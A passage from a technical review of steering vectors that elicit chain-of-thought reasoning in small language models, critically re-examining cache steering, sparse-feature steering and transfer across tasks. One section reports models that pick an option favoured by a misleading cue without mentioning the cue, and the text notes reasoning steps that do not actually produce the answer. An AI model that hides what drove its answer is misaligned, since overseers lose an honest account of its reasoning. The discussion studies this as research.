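The experiment would be easy to run because it needs no data beyond what Belitsky and colleagues already have. Each student would answer the same test questions under five conditions: the plain question, the step-by-step prompt, worked examples with GPT-4o's reasoning, the same examples with only their answers, and the vector made from the last two prompts.

The vector is the difference between prompts with full reasoning and prompts with only answers, so it should reproduce the difference between their effects. Suppose a student scores 55% on plain questions, 57% with answers-only examples and 60% with full reasoning. The reasoning adds 3 points, so a vector that raises the student from 55% to 58% reproduces that whole gain. Answers-only examples might instead lower the score below 55% by teaching the student to answer at once. Part of the vector's effect would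 then be to discourage immediate answers, which a short instruction can do just as well. That would explain why the vector ties with the step-by-step prompt.

The few-shot prompts should come in two versions, one with the same examples for every question and one with examples selected for each question. The first is the fairer comparison because the vector is also the same for every question. The second would show how much the student loses without relevant steps to look at. A run with a forced first word would test whether the vector does more than change the opening. The researchers would pick the vector's strength, the number of examples and the wording of the instruction on training questions, giving each method the same number of attempts.

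The comparison is most informative for students that improve when their prompt includes examples of GPT-4o's reasoning. If the steering vector gives these students most of that improvement, and more than the step-by-step instruction does, it can replace the examples. If it only matches the instruction, averaging has removed the useful part of GPT-4o's solutions.

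## What the vector carries: style, length or better reasoning

The prompts used to build a cache-steering vector differ in layout, length and content, so the vector could carry a writing style, a tendency to write longer answers, or better reasoning. If it carries a style, steered answers should follow the layout of the examples whether or not the answers are correct. If it carries a tendency to write longer answers, other methods that produce equally long answers should raise accuracy just as much. Only better reasoning should raise accuracy when layout and length stay the same.

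### Five styles in one small model

To test the effect of style, Belitsky and colleagues took 20 ARC-Challenge questions with their correct answers and prepared several solutions to each, all reaching the same answer and differing only in style. They extracted one vector per style and used each to steer the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 on 20 test questions. They mention six solutions per question but report on five styles.

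| Style | Pattern in the solutions | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise reasoning | "Step 1: … Step 2: …" | 95% (19 of 20) |
| Strategy and execution | "Strategy: … Solution: …" | 35% (7 of 20) |
| Causal chain | "If …, then … Therefore …" | 95% (19 of 20) |
| Annotated deduction | "[Premise] → [Inference]" | 15% (3 of 20) |
| Analogical reasoning | "This is similar to … Thus, we can infer …" | 90% (18 of 20) |

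Three of the five styles transferred almost completely. This is the best evidence that the vector carries the style of the solutions, because the questions and answers were the same for every style. The experiment has no unsteered baseline, but SmolLM2's unsteered answers on this benchmark average 22 tokens, which leaves little room for numbered steps.

The figures for the two weak styles are less certain. Belitsky and colleagues report 35% for strategy and execution in their table but half in their discussion, and 15% for annotated deduction in the main text but one in ten in an appendix. Every strategy answer began with "Strategy:", and half of them then repeated the word in a loop. Perhaps the discussion counts all the answers that did not loop, while the table counts only the seven of those that went on to a solution. With only 20 answers, an observed 35% is compatible with a true rate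 from about 15% to 59%.

A fixed edit could easily cause such a loop. It stays in the cache at constant strength, so if it makes "Strategy:" likely at the start of the answer, it keeps doing so after the model has written the word. Xie's constant-strength vector produced "Since Since Since" in the same way. Numbered steps avoid the problem because each step label naturally leads to the next. Belitsky and colleagues used default strengths for all the styles and suspect that the looping style needed a lower one.

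Annotated deduction failed differently. Many answers opened with a bracketed word or phrase, as in "[Farms] in Wyoming were", and then continued as ordinary prose. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the format is rare in the model's training text, so the vector had little learned behavior to strengthen.

The successes may also depend mostly on the answer's opening words. All the analogical answers began with "Just like". For some of the vectors that Xie and Sinii and colleagues studied, forcing a single first word had much the same effect as steering. Starting an unsteered answer with "Just like" or "Step 1:" might also produce these styles, but Belitsky and colleagues did not test this.

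Belitsky and colleagues' published examples show that an answer can have the form of a reasoning style without sound content. One question asks what happens to a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact. The correct answer is that its days get shorter, but the analogical answer began by claiming that fast-rotating planets tend to have more massive cores. The annotated answer put "Planetary density will decrease" in brackets, which looks like a copied answer option. Belitsky and colleagues do not report accuracy by style, so the experiment cannot show whether any style helps the student reason.

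### Longer answers and what they cost

Steering also makes answers much longer. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer over the six students.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Step-by-step prompt | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 121 | 190 | 304 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65 | 146 | 299 |
| PIQA | 119 | 201 | 364 |
| GSM8K | 174 | 191 | 181 |
| All four | 120 | 182 | 287 |

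Writing more was not enough to make Phi-4-mini or the one-billion-parameter Llama more accurate. Phi-4-mini wrote the longest steered answers, averaging 329 tokens compared with 108 without steering. On CommonsenseQA, its answers grew from 62 to 443 tokens, but its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The Llama model wrote three times as much on PIQA, and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

GSM8K is the exception, with steered answers only 4% longer than unsteered ones. This is probably partly because the students already write out their working on it. The low steering strengths chosen for this benchmark may also have limited the increase.

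Cache steering adds almost no overhead per token, but it makes answers longer and therefore slower. At about 10 milliseconds per token, the average answer takes 1.2 seconds without steering and 2.9 seconds with it. For Phi-4-mini, the time rises from 1.1 to 3.3 seconds. Any chain of thought takes extra time, so the fairer comparison is with the step-by-step prompt, which is about as accurate and takes 1.8 seconds. Steering therefore needs 58% more output for about the same accuracy. Each additional correct answer takes about 13,000 extra tokens with steering and about 4,400 with the prompt.

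The instruction that steering replaces also adds little time, because the model processes prompt tokens in parallel but generates output tokens one at a time. Removing a phrase from the prompt saves less time than generating another hundred tokens adds.

Cache steering's speed advantage over activation steering is uncertain for the same reason. At 15 milliseconds per token, an activation-steered answer of up to 191 tokens would take less time than a cache-steered answer of average length. Belitsky and colleagues do not report how long activation-steered answers were.

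### Separating reasoning from length

Other experiments have separated the effect on length from the effect on accuracy. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity changed when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer. They used 1,000 GSM8K training problems for the search and kept one to ten features per model. They then activated these features only at the first generated token, with a prompt that told the model to answer without explanation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

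| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |

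Steering gave the eight-billion-parameter Llama 89% of the prompt's gain with about a third of the text it wrote when prompted, so most of the prompted text was unnecessary. The smallest model matched the prompt only by writing almost as much, which suggests that very small students may need extra length that larger ones don't.

He et al. also tried the reverse, subtracting the contribution of 25 such features throughout Qwen3-4B's answers to step-by-step prompts. The model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its answers grew from 421 to 479 tokens. They conclude that long output alone is not enough for reliable reasoning.

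Part of this fall may come from unfinished answers. The model's prompted answers on GPQA Diamond averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied, which suggests a limit of about 512. Answers averaging 479 tokens would often reach that limit. A limit is less likely to explain the result on a logic task, where some answers ran much longer. Suppression lowered accuracy there from 98.8% to 62.8%, while answers shortened only from 458 to 401 tokens. But He and colleagues did not test suppressing 25 randomly chosen features, so we can't rule out that suppressing any 25 would lower accuracy by a similar amount.

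To test whether the main feature in the eight-billion-parameter Llama merely tracks wording, He et al. asked the model to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but without any calculation. The feature was even less active than when the model was prompted to answer directly. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" did activate it. Its activity had almost no correlation with whether an answer was right, so it does not seem to measure the quality of reasoning. He et al. describe it as a signal that the model has entered a reasoning mode. Activating it changed the most likely first token from an answer-like symbol or number to "Let".

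An averaged vector worked less reliably than individual features. He et al. built one from the difference between the two prompts at the last prompt token, much as in cache steering, and added it to the hidden state. On GSM8K, it raised Llama's accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.3% reached with a single feature. But it raised Gemma-3-4B's only to 16.2%, compared with 74.0% using features, and had no effect on Qwen3-4B. They suggest that averaging mixes the reasoning signal with formatting and wordiness. That would fit the long answers in cache steering, though the vector may also have failed because it was poorly tuned or added at the wrong layer.

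Steering can improve accuracy while shortening answers. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model steered towards brevity scored 72.5% on a set of competition problems, six points more than the best rival method, with 14.5% fewer tokens. On two of the three models in that study, some rival methods cut more text but lost a lot of accuracy. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so they have more to cut than the students in cache steering.

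### Fewer and fuller steps

DenseSteer is meant to change how reasoning is organised instead of how much there is. Ouyang and colleagues based it on their finding that stronger Qwen2.5 models reason in fewer, fuller steps, which they measured in eight sampled solutions to each GSM8K test problem. This comparison cannot show that fuller steps cause better answers, since larger models also store more knowledge and make fewer minor errors.

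The measure also partly depends on formatting. A step is the text between two blank lines, so a 200-token solution in eight paragraphs has a density of 25 tokens per step. Merging the same text into five paragraphs raises the density to 40, although the reasoning is unchanged.

When Ouyang and colleagues prompted small models to write densely, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.6% to 20.0% for the three-billion-parameter Qwen and from 79.0% to 31.3% for the Llama of the same size. Some of the drop may come from answers in a format that the grading software missed. But it also suggests that the models need space to write out their reasoning, and that a strong model's compact layout is more a result of its ability than a cause of it.

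Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, argue that density is "load-bearing", meaning that it reflects the computation and isn't a surface feature of the writing. They measure the density of a step by how hard its tokens were for the model to predict:

$$\text{LP}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t\in s} -\log p_t$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens in step $s$, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. A step of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has a density of 0.30, while a step of three tokens at 0.9 each has a density of 0.11. A step full of predictable phrases therefore has a low density, however long it is.

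The main evidence for the claim about density is an experiment with the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 60 GSM8K problems. Inserting a corrective phrase whenever density varied too much during a solution reduced the number of correct answers from 36 to 5, a drop too large to be due to chance. But inserting a phrase in the middle of a step interrupts the calculation as well as changing its density, and the paper doesn't report a test with neutral phrases inserted at the same points. The result shows that a model's working is easy to disrupt, which is a weaker claim than the one about density.

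They also claim that density is more even in correct answers than in wrong ones for ordinary fine-tuned models, and less even for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their numbers do not support this reversal. They define the gap as the variance in density among correct solutions minus the variance among wrong ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap is positive for both kinds of model (0.020 and 0.013), so correct solutions were less even in both. They also attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek-AI trained the distilled models by supervised fine-tuning alone.

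In a small test of cache steering without a teacher, Kalhan and colleagues averaged the cache difference between 20 prompts for step-by-step reasoning and 20 for direct answers, and added it to the values in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The steered model solved 32 of the 60 problems, compared with 31 without steering. With only a self-written hint about each problem's structure, the model solved 28, and with both the hint and the vector it solved 39. The combination looks promising, but one standard error on 60 questions is about six percentage points, and they acknowledge that their accuracy comparisons have little statistical power.

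### Whether the source of the reasoning matters

If a vector distills a teacher's reasoning, its effect should depend on who wrote the solutions. Wu and colleagues extracted vectors for GSM8K either from the dataset's solutions, which are typically human-written, or from solutions the model wrote itself. They found little difference in accuracy and infer that the benefit doesn't depend much on wording or style.

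This seems to contradict the style experiment, but Belitsky and colleagues counted answers with the right layout, while Wu and colleagues counted correct answers. A vector can carry the layout of its source even if vectors from every source affect accuracy equally. Unlike Belitsky and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also took their vectors from the tokens of the final answer, after the reasoning, where little of the reasoning's style may remain.

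The comparison supports the view that steering releases reasoning the model already has, because the model's own solutions were about as useful as those from elsewhere. But it covers only one kind of vector on one benchmark, and neither source of solutions was a much stronger model. The DenseSteer experiments come closer to testing a stronger teacher. On GSM8K, vectors made from the solutions of a larger model in the same family gave 85.3% accuracy for the three-billion-parameter Qwen and 80.9% for the Llama of the same size. Vectors made from GPT-5.1's rewrites of the student's own solutions gave 84.8% and 79.7%. These differences are no larger than about one standard error, so there is little sign that the larger model's reasoning helped.

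Ouyang and colleagues suggest why a strong teacher's text might not help. On 200 GSM8K problems, they measured how improbable different solutions were to the three-billion-parameter Qwen, using the same average of $-\log p_t$ over whole solutions. Solutions from a Llama model were more improbable than those from a larger Qwen, and GPT-5.1's rewrites of the student's own solutions were the most probable. A vector averaged over unfamiliar text may mostly reflect that unfamiliarity. GPT-4o's solutions could have this problem in cache steering, but nobody has measured how improbable they are to the six students.

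### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Even when a correct answer follows a sensible chain of thought, the chain may not have produced it. In the steered answer about windshield wipers, the text is laid out as an argument, with context, purpose and a "therefore", but the final choice doesn't follow from the reasoning. Early on, the text mentions that wipers improve visibility in rain and fog, which is enough to pick the right option. It then settles on less stopping and starting, a benefit that none of the four options mentions, and ends with a wrong choice.

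Belitsky and colleagues acknowledge that steering sometimes produces well-structured reasoning with a wrong conclusion. They do not report how many wrong answers it corrected or how many correct ones it spoiled. For the one-billion-parameter Llama on ARC-Challenge, the net gain was 16 questions out of about 1,170. That gain could have come from correcting 20 answers and spoiling 4, which would look like better inference, or from correcting 116 and spoiling 100, which would look more like a reshuffling of uncertain answers.

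Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps affect a model's answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the change in the probability of its original answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed too:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\,|P_1(s)-P_1(s')| + |P_0(s)-P_0(s')|\,\Big)$$

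TTS stands for true-thinking score, $s$ is the original step and $s'$ is the altered one. $P_1$ is the probability of the original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and $P_0$ is the same probability when they are altered. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is then (0.05 + 0.30)/2 = 0.175. The score includes the case with altered earlier steps because a model can recover from one wrong number if the earlier steps contain the right ones.

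Most steps had very little effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of the steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model scored 0.005 or less, compared with nearly 30% for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps.

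Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on its own shortened solutions, and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. They report a 66% reduction in length, but their figures show a drop from 732 to 488 tokens, which is a third.

A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless. The model may be able to get the answer without any working, or a later check may duplicate an earlier calculation. All these models write much longer solutions than the cache-steered students. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the 167 extra tokens in the average steered answer are extra reasoning.

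Steering may help simply by making the model explain before it answers. In the published examples, the unsteered one-billion-parameter Llama chooses an answer and then explains it, while the steered model explains first, so only the steered model's steps can affect its choice. This change in order is a plausible source of the gains on ARC-Challenge, and it would also explain the lack of gains on GSM8K, where the students already work through the problem before answering.

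The edit could also affect the choice directly, because it stays in the cache while the student picks a letter. To test this, researchers could give the steered explanation to an unsteered copy of the student and ask it for the letter. If accuracy stays the same, the gain comes from the text. They could then alter facts or numbers in the explanation to see whether the copy uses its content.

### Three missing controls

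None of the comparisons that Belitsky and colleagues ran isolates what the vector carries.

Random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ran this control on a vector meant to make models ignore a misleading step. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, their vector restored the correct answer in 57% of cases, with the best layer chosen each time. Random vectors did so in 38%. When steering was instead meant to make models follow a wrong step, the real vector had an effect in 40% of cases and random vectors in only 6%. Disturbing a model can thus correct a fair number of mistakes by accident. For cache steering, each random vector should get the same search over strengths as the real one, since the search alone can produce a small gain.

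Length-matched vectors would test whether the students benefit from reasoning or only from writing more before they choose. The negative examples could be as long as the positive ones but contain no inference, such as a restatement of the question in numbered sentences. Subtracting them would remove most of the vector's tendency to produce long, orderly answers. If the remaining vector still raised accuracy, it would carry something closer to reasoning. The researchers would also need to check that the two sets of steered answers had similar lengths.

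Comparing vectors built from different teachers' solutions would test the claim about distillation. GPT-4o, a weaker model and the student itself could each solve the same questions, with all solutions rewritten to the same layout and length. A fourth set could keep GPT-4o's wording but contain wrong steps. If GPT-4o's correct solutions gave clearly better vectors than the other three sets, the teacher's reasoning would matter. If the student's own solutions worked just as well, GPT-4o would be supplying a layout that the student could have learned from a template.

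## Transfer to other tasks and other models

Researchers can mean three things when they write that steering transfers. The weakest claim is that one method works on many tasks, with a new vector for each. The other two are *task transfer*, where a vector made from one task also helps on another, and *model transfer*, where a vector made in one model helps in a different one.

Without task transfer, each new kind of question needs its own worked solutions and its own search for settings. Transfer also gives evidence about what the vector encodes, because a vector that helps equally with arithmetic, logic and biology is unlikely to encode steps specific to any one of them.

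### A new vector for every task

The evidence for cache steering supports only the weakest claim, because Belitsky and colleagues made and tuned a separate vector for each student and benchmark and never tested a vector on a different benchmark. They even built and tested their style vectors on the same benchmark, ARC-Challenge. The best steering strengths were lower on GSM8K than on the other benchmarks, so a vector that points in the right direction might still fail on a new task unless its strength is retuned.

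Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, go further and build a new vector for every question. They run an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each training question with and without "Let's think step by step", and record the difference between the hidden states at the last token. Instead of averaging all the differences, they sort them into clusters of similar ones and average within each cluster. They call these averages *prototypes* and suggest that each represents a different reasoning strategy. For a new question with hidden state $h$, the steering vector is

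$$v(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{h\cdot\mu_j}{\lVert\mu_j\rVert^2}\,\mu_j$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the prototypes. The more $h$ already points along a prototype, the more of that prototype goes into the vector. Kayan and Zhang add a multiple of $v(h)$ at the first output token only.

They made and tested the prototypes separately for each dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy with a prompt that neither asks for reasoning nor forbids it. AQuA-RAT consists of multiple-choice algebra problems, and the last five tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests.

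| Task | Test questions | Unsteered | Average-difference vector | Per-question vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 68 | 74 | 78 |
| AQuA-RAT | 254 | 46 | 50 | 53 |
| Intersecting shapes | 1,000 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 |
| Order of events | 200 | 57.0 | 50.5 | 58.5 |
| Rhymes | 190 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
| Checkmate in one move | 699 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Physics | 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

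The gains on GSM8K and on intersecting shapes are several times the standard error. Kayan and Zhang describe the improvements as consistent across all three benchmarks, but they are tiny or absent on the other BIG-Bench tasks. Kayan and Zhang tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the five BIG-Bench tasks, with three prompts each. The per-question vector raised accuracy in 5 of the 15 cases, lowered it in 3 and left it unchanged in 7. The average-difference vector always came from the task it was tested on, yet it lowered accuracy in 10 cases, so transfer can fail even within a single task.

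The per-question vectors may also point in nearly the same direction. Kayan and Zhang found that the prototypes for a dataset lie only 8 to 22 degrees apart. For example, two prototypes of length one that are 20 degrees apart could be (1, 0) and (0.94, 0.34). A question with the hidden state (2, 1) then gets the vector (4.1, 0.8), and one with the hidden state (1, 3) gets (2.8, 0.7). The hidden states are 45 degrees apart, but the vectors are less than 3 degrees apart and differ mainly in length. The method may therefore amount to using the average vector with a strength that varies by question. Kayan and Zhang compare it only with an average vector applied at the same strength to every question, so the advantage could come from varying the strength rather than from choosing a strategy.

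They tried to separate the effect of the prototypes' direction from that of their length by rescaling every prototype to length one. This could not have changed accuracy, because the formula divides by each prototype's squared length, so $v(h)$ is the same whatever that length is. They nevertheless take the unchanged accuracy as evidence that steering works because of the prototypes' direction.

### Vectors on tasks they did not come from

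Zhang and Viteri tested their vector on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The vector was not derived from SAT questions. Their percentages correspond to 220 questions. Llama solved 130 with a step-by-step prompt, 135 with the vector added once, and 138 with the vector added at every token. Mistral solved 88, 85 and 93, respectively. One standard error is about seven questions, so the vector did about as well as the prompt. Without a score for the plain question, it is unclear how much either helped.

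The vector's source questions also included none from ARC-Challenge, although Zhang and Viteri do not point this out. Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 60.8% with the prompt to 66.6% with the vector added once, or about 70 more correct answers. This is the largest gain over the prompt in their results, and sampling error can't explain it. However, the vector's sources included MMLU, which also has many multiple-choice science questions, so this was transfer between similar tasks. Llama's gain on ARC-Challenge was under one point.

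Wu and colleagues tested task transfer more directly by adding extracted vectors from three datasets, one at a time, to Qwen2.5-Math-7B while it solved 1,000 of the harder MATH problems.

| Source of the vector | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No vector | 479 |
| MMLU-Pro | 485 |
| GSM8K | 486 |
| MATH, harder problems | 497 |

A natural measure of transfer is the share of the target's own gain that a borrowed vector achieves:

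$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{borrowed} - \text{none}}{\text{own} - \text{none}}$$

The GSM8K vector achieves 7/18 (39%) of the gain seen when the vector and benchmark come from the same dataset, and the MMLU-Pro vector achieves 6/18 (33%). These percentages mean very little because chance alone can easily change the total by about 10 problems. Gains of six and seven problems are within that range, and even the same-dataset gain of 18 is less than two standard deviations. The study also reported the best layer for each benchmark, which may inflate the gains.

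Wu and colleagues conclude that a vector is a "portable, generalizable representation of a reasoning process". Their results are equally compatible with this conclusion and with no task transfer. They also recommend adding trained vectors at the first layer for unseen tasks, which have no labelled questions for choosing a layer. But the scores in the transfer test match those of the extracted vectors, so no transfer result supports the recommendation about trained vectors.

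Other studies offer limited and mixed evidence of transfer between tasks. Højer and colleagues' deduction vector helped Mistral on GSM8K about as much as a GSM8K vector did, but DenseSteer's GSM8K vector lowered the one-billion-parameter Llama's score on MATH-500. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained on either GSM8K or MATH also worked on the other, though this may reflect answer formatting, since putting the answer in a box helps equally on both.

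### Mathematics to science

Tang and colleagues used GLoRE to try a larger transfer, from mathematics to science. They plotted hidden states after long and short solutions in several subjects. The shift from short to long looked similar across subjects, which suggested that a vector from mathematics could start long reasoning in the others. But the states for physics, chemistry and biology were more scattered than those for mathematics. Tang and colleagues inferred that these subjects also require subject-specific information, so for GPQA Diamond they combined the mathematics vector with stored states from solved problems in the relevant subjects.

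Removing one part at a time shows what each contributed. The table gives correct answers out of 198, calculated from the published percentages.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt only | 61 | 40 |
| Mathematics vector | 64 | 53 |
| States from solved science problems | 67 | 51 |
| Both | 72 | 60 |

Only the second row tests task transfer. With the mathematics vector, Qwen answered three more questions correctly, well within the standard error of about six. Llama answered 13 more correctly, but this only raised its score from below chance to roughly chance, which is about 50 correct answers on these four-option questions. A model that scores below chance is often failing to give valid answers, and the vector may have fixed this without improving Llama's reasoning about chemistry.

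The subtraction also mattered little here. When Tang and colleagues used the average state after long solutions alone, instead of the difference between long and short solutions, the full method still got 70 and 60 answers right. Without subtraction, the average keeps everything that mathematics problems have in common, so this result is not evidence that a purer reasoning direction transfers better.

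### Sparse features instead of averages

He and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate reasoning from the formatting and wordiness that an average picks up along with it. A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature activities $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

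The function $\phi$ keeps only the stronger activities. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ from few active features, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable concept.

He and colleagues took the features that differed most between step-by-step and direct prompts, activated them one at a time on held-out training problems, and kept those that reliably helped. To steer, they raise the activity of the chosen features, giving $z'$, and add only the resulting change to the hidden state:

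$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

Any reconstruction error cancels out because it affects both terms. If only one feature changes, from 0 to 15, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is (0.2, −0.1), the model's state shifts by (3, −1.5). So this method, like ordinary steering, adds a vector with a fixed direction, but researchers find that direction differently.

They tested both kinds of vector from GSM8K on a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard, in which the model must work out the order of three objects from a few clues. Every prompt asked for the answer without explanation. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

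| Model | Test | Unsteered | Average-difference vector | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 24.5% (17) | 68.4% (88) | 73.3% (83) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deduction | 50.8% (3) | 56.0% (3) | 61.6% (53) |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 34.5% (32) | 34.6% (32) | 60.0% (141) |
| Qwen3-4B | Deduction | 83.2% (13) | 83.6% (13) | 88.4% (74) |
| Gemma-3-4B | GSM8K | 8.4% (6) | 16.2% (46) | 74.0% (243) |
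| Gemma-3-4B | Deduction | 59.6% (5) | 59.6% (5) | 65.6% (191) |

Llama gives the clearest evidence on task transfer because it is the only one of the three models in which the average vector worked well on GSM8K, the task it came from. The vector made GSM8K answers five times as long and raised accuracy by 44 points. On the deduction task, the model still answered in three tokens, so any change in accuracy did not come from written reasoning steps. With Qwen and Gemma, the vector had little or no effect even on GSM8K, so there was not much to transfer.

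The sparse features started a chain of thought on both tasks in all three models. Over all six models in the study, they raised accuracy on the deduction task by an average of 9.6 points. The changes ranged from a gain of 26.8 points for the smallest Qwen to a loss of 0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which already scored 94%. The comparison with the average vector is somewhat unfair because He and colleagues tested the features in a trial before using them, but tuned only the strength of the average vector. Someone could run the same kind of trial on average vectors from different layers or tokens and keep the best.

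He and colleagues also looked for features separately in GSM8K, GPQA and the deduction task. Among the 25 leading candidates from each, GSM8K shared about 5 with GPQA and 4 with the deduction task, while GPQA and the deduction task shared about 11. So even with sparse features, most of the leading candidates depend on the dataset. Yet a feature found in GPQA raised accuracy on the other two tasks.

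Oddly, that feature did not help on GPQA itself, and features from GSM8K lowered the GPQA scores of four of the six models. Steering may have failed there mostly because the models could not finish their answers, which were apparently limited to about 512 tokens. This is likelier than He and colleagues' suggestion that GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning. With a step-by-step prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 41.9% to 19.7%, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues also tested a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote more than 3,500 tokens per question. Steering raised its GPQA accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%, and a step-by-step prompt gave 42.9%.

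### Effects that follow the target task

If a steering vector from one task has no effect on another, it may be the wrong vector, or no vector may help on the new task. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, distinguished these possibilities for a different behaviour, mentioning a misleading cue in the chain of thought. They gave models multiple-choice questions with such a cue, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong option. Models often pick that option without mentioning the cue. They made vectors from the average difference between answers that mentioned the cue and answers that didn't, then measured how much steering increased such mentions.

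Steering worked reliably in only one of three models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With a vector made for the same dataset, mentions rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6 on GPQA. Vectors made for another dataset had about the same effect as the target dataset's own. Across all three models, a vector's effect on a new dataset correlated at 0.97 with the effect of that dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the vector's effect on the dataset it was made for.

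Part of the first correlation is an artefact, because both effects were measured on the same test questions and against the same unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues measured them on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75, and they estimate that the smaller samples caused the rest of the drop. In a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, vectors from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard increased mentions on GPQA but not on the datasets they came from.

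How Nguyen and colleagues built the vector also mattered little. On MMLU, four methods raised Gemma's mentions by 24 to 28 points, and one of them used only fixed templates instead of the model's own answers. This is encouraging for transfer, but the same result would also appear if adding almost any vector at the right layer made the model mention its prompt more often. They also chose the layer separately for each setting, which further complicates the interpretation.

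The study measured whether models mentioned a cue, which takes one sentence, while solving a problem takes a series of correct steps. Steering tended to leave accuracy about the same or slightly lower. The study's main lesson for reasoning vectors is that a transfer test needs the target model's own vector as a reference. Without that reference, it is unclear whether a weak result is due to the vector's source.

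### Why a vector may work only on its own dataset

Averaging removes what is specific to single questions, but not what is specific to a dataset. One can write the difference for question $i$ in dataset $d$ as

$$\delta_i = r + u_d + \varepsilon_i$$

where $r$ is the part due to reasoning, $u_d$ is a part that all questions in the dataset share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is particular to the question. The average over $N$ questions approaches $r + u_d$ as $N$ grows. A thousand more questions from GSM8K shrink the last term and leave $u_d$ untouched.

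The form of the direct answer is a likely source of $u_d$. A model that answers at once begins with a number or a dollar sign on GSM8K, but with a letter on a multiple-choice task. Suppose the GSM8K vector raises the score of "Let" as the first token by 3 and lowers the score of "$" by 3. If these scores were 1 and 5, they become 4 and 2, and the model starts to reason. On the deduction task, suppose "Let" starts at 1 and the letter of the chosen option at 8. The vector raises "Let" to 4 but leaves the letter at 8, so the model still answers at once. This would explain why Llama wrote three tokens on the deduction task with a vector that worked so well on GSM8K, though He and colleagues did not trace the cause and say only that the vector may capture dataset-specific differences.

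Subject matter captured in the steering vector may also limit transfer. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to predict the subject of a MATH problem from a model's hidden state. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among seven subjects. They then estimated the four directions along which the questions differed most and removed them from their steering vector, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.6 points. The gain is small, but they tested on the same kind of problems the vector came from, where subject matter left in the vector should do the least harm.

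Pooling several datasets is a simpler remedy. If the parts $u_d$ are unrelated, averaging over many datasets shrinks them, as averaging over questions shrinks $\varepsilon_i$. Zhang and Viteri partly did this by using a mixed set of questions, which may be why their vector still worked on other exams. Cache steering could do the same by computing a single vector from all four of its benchmarks.

### From one model to another

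The numbers in a steering vector have no meaning outside the model they come from. If the first and second numbers in every hidden state of a model were swapped, and its weights rearranged to match, the model would write exactly the same text, but a steering vector of (2, 0) would have to become (0, 2). Similarly, two models that start training from different random weights end up with different arrangements. A model fine-tuned from another inherits its arrangement, so a vector has a fair chance of working in both.

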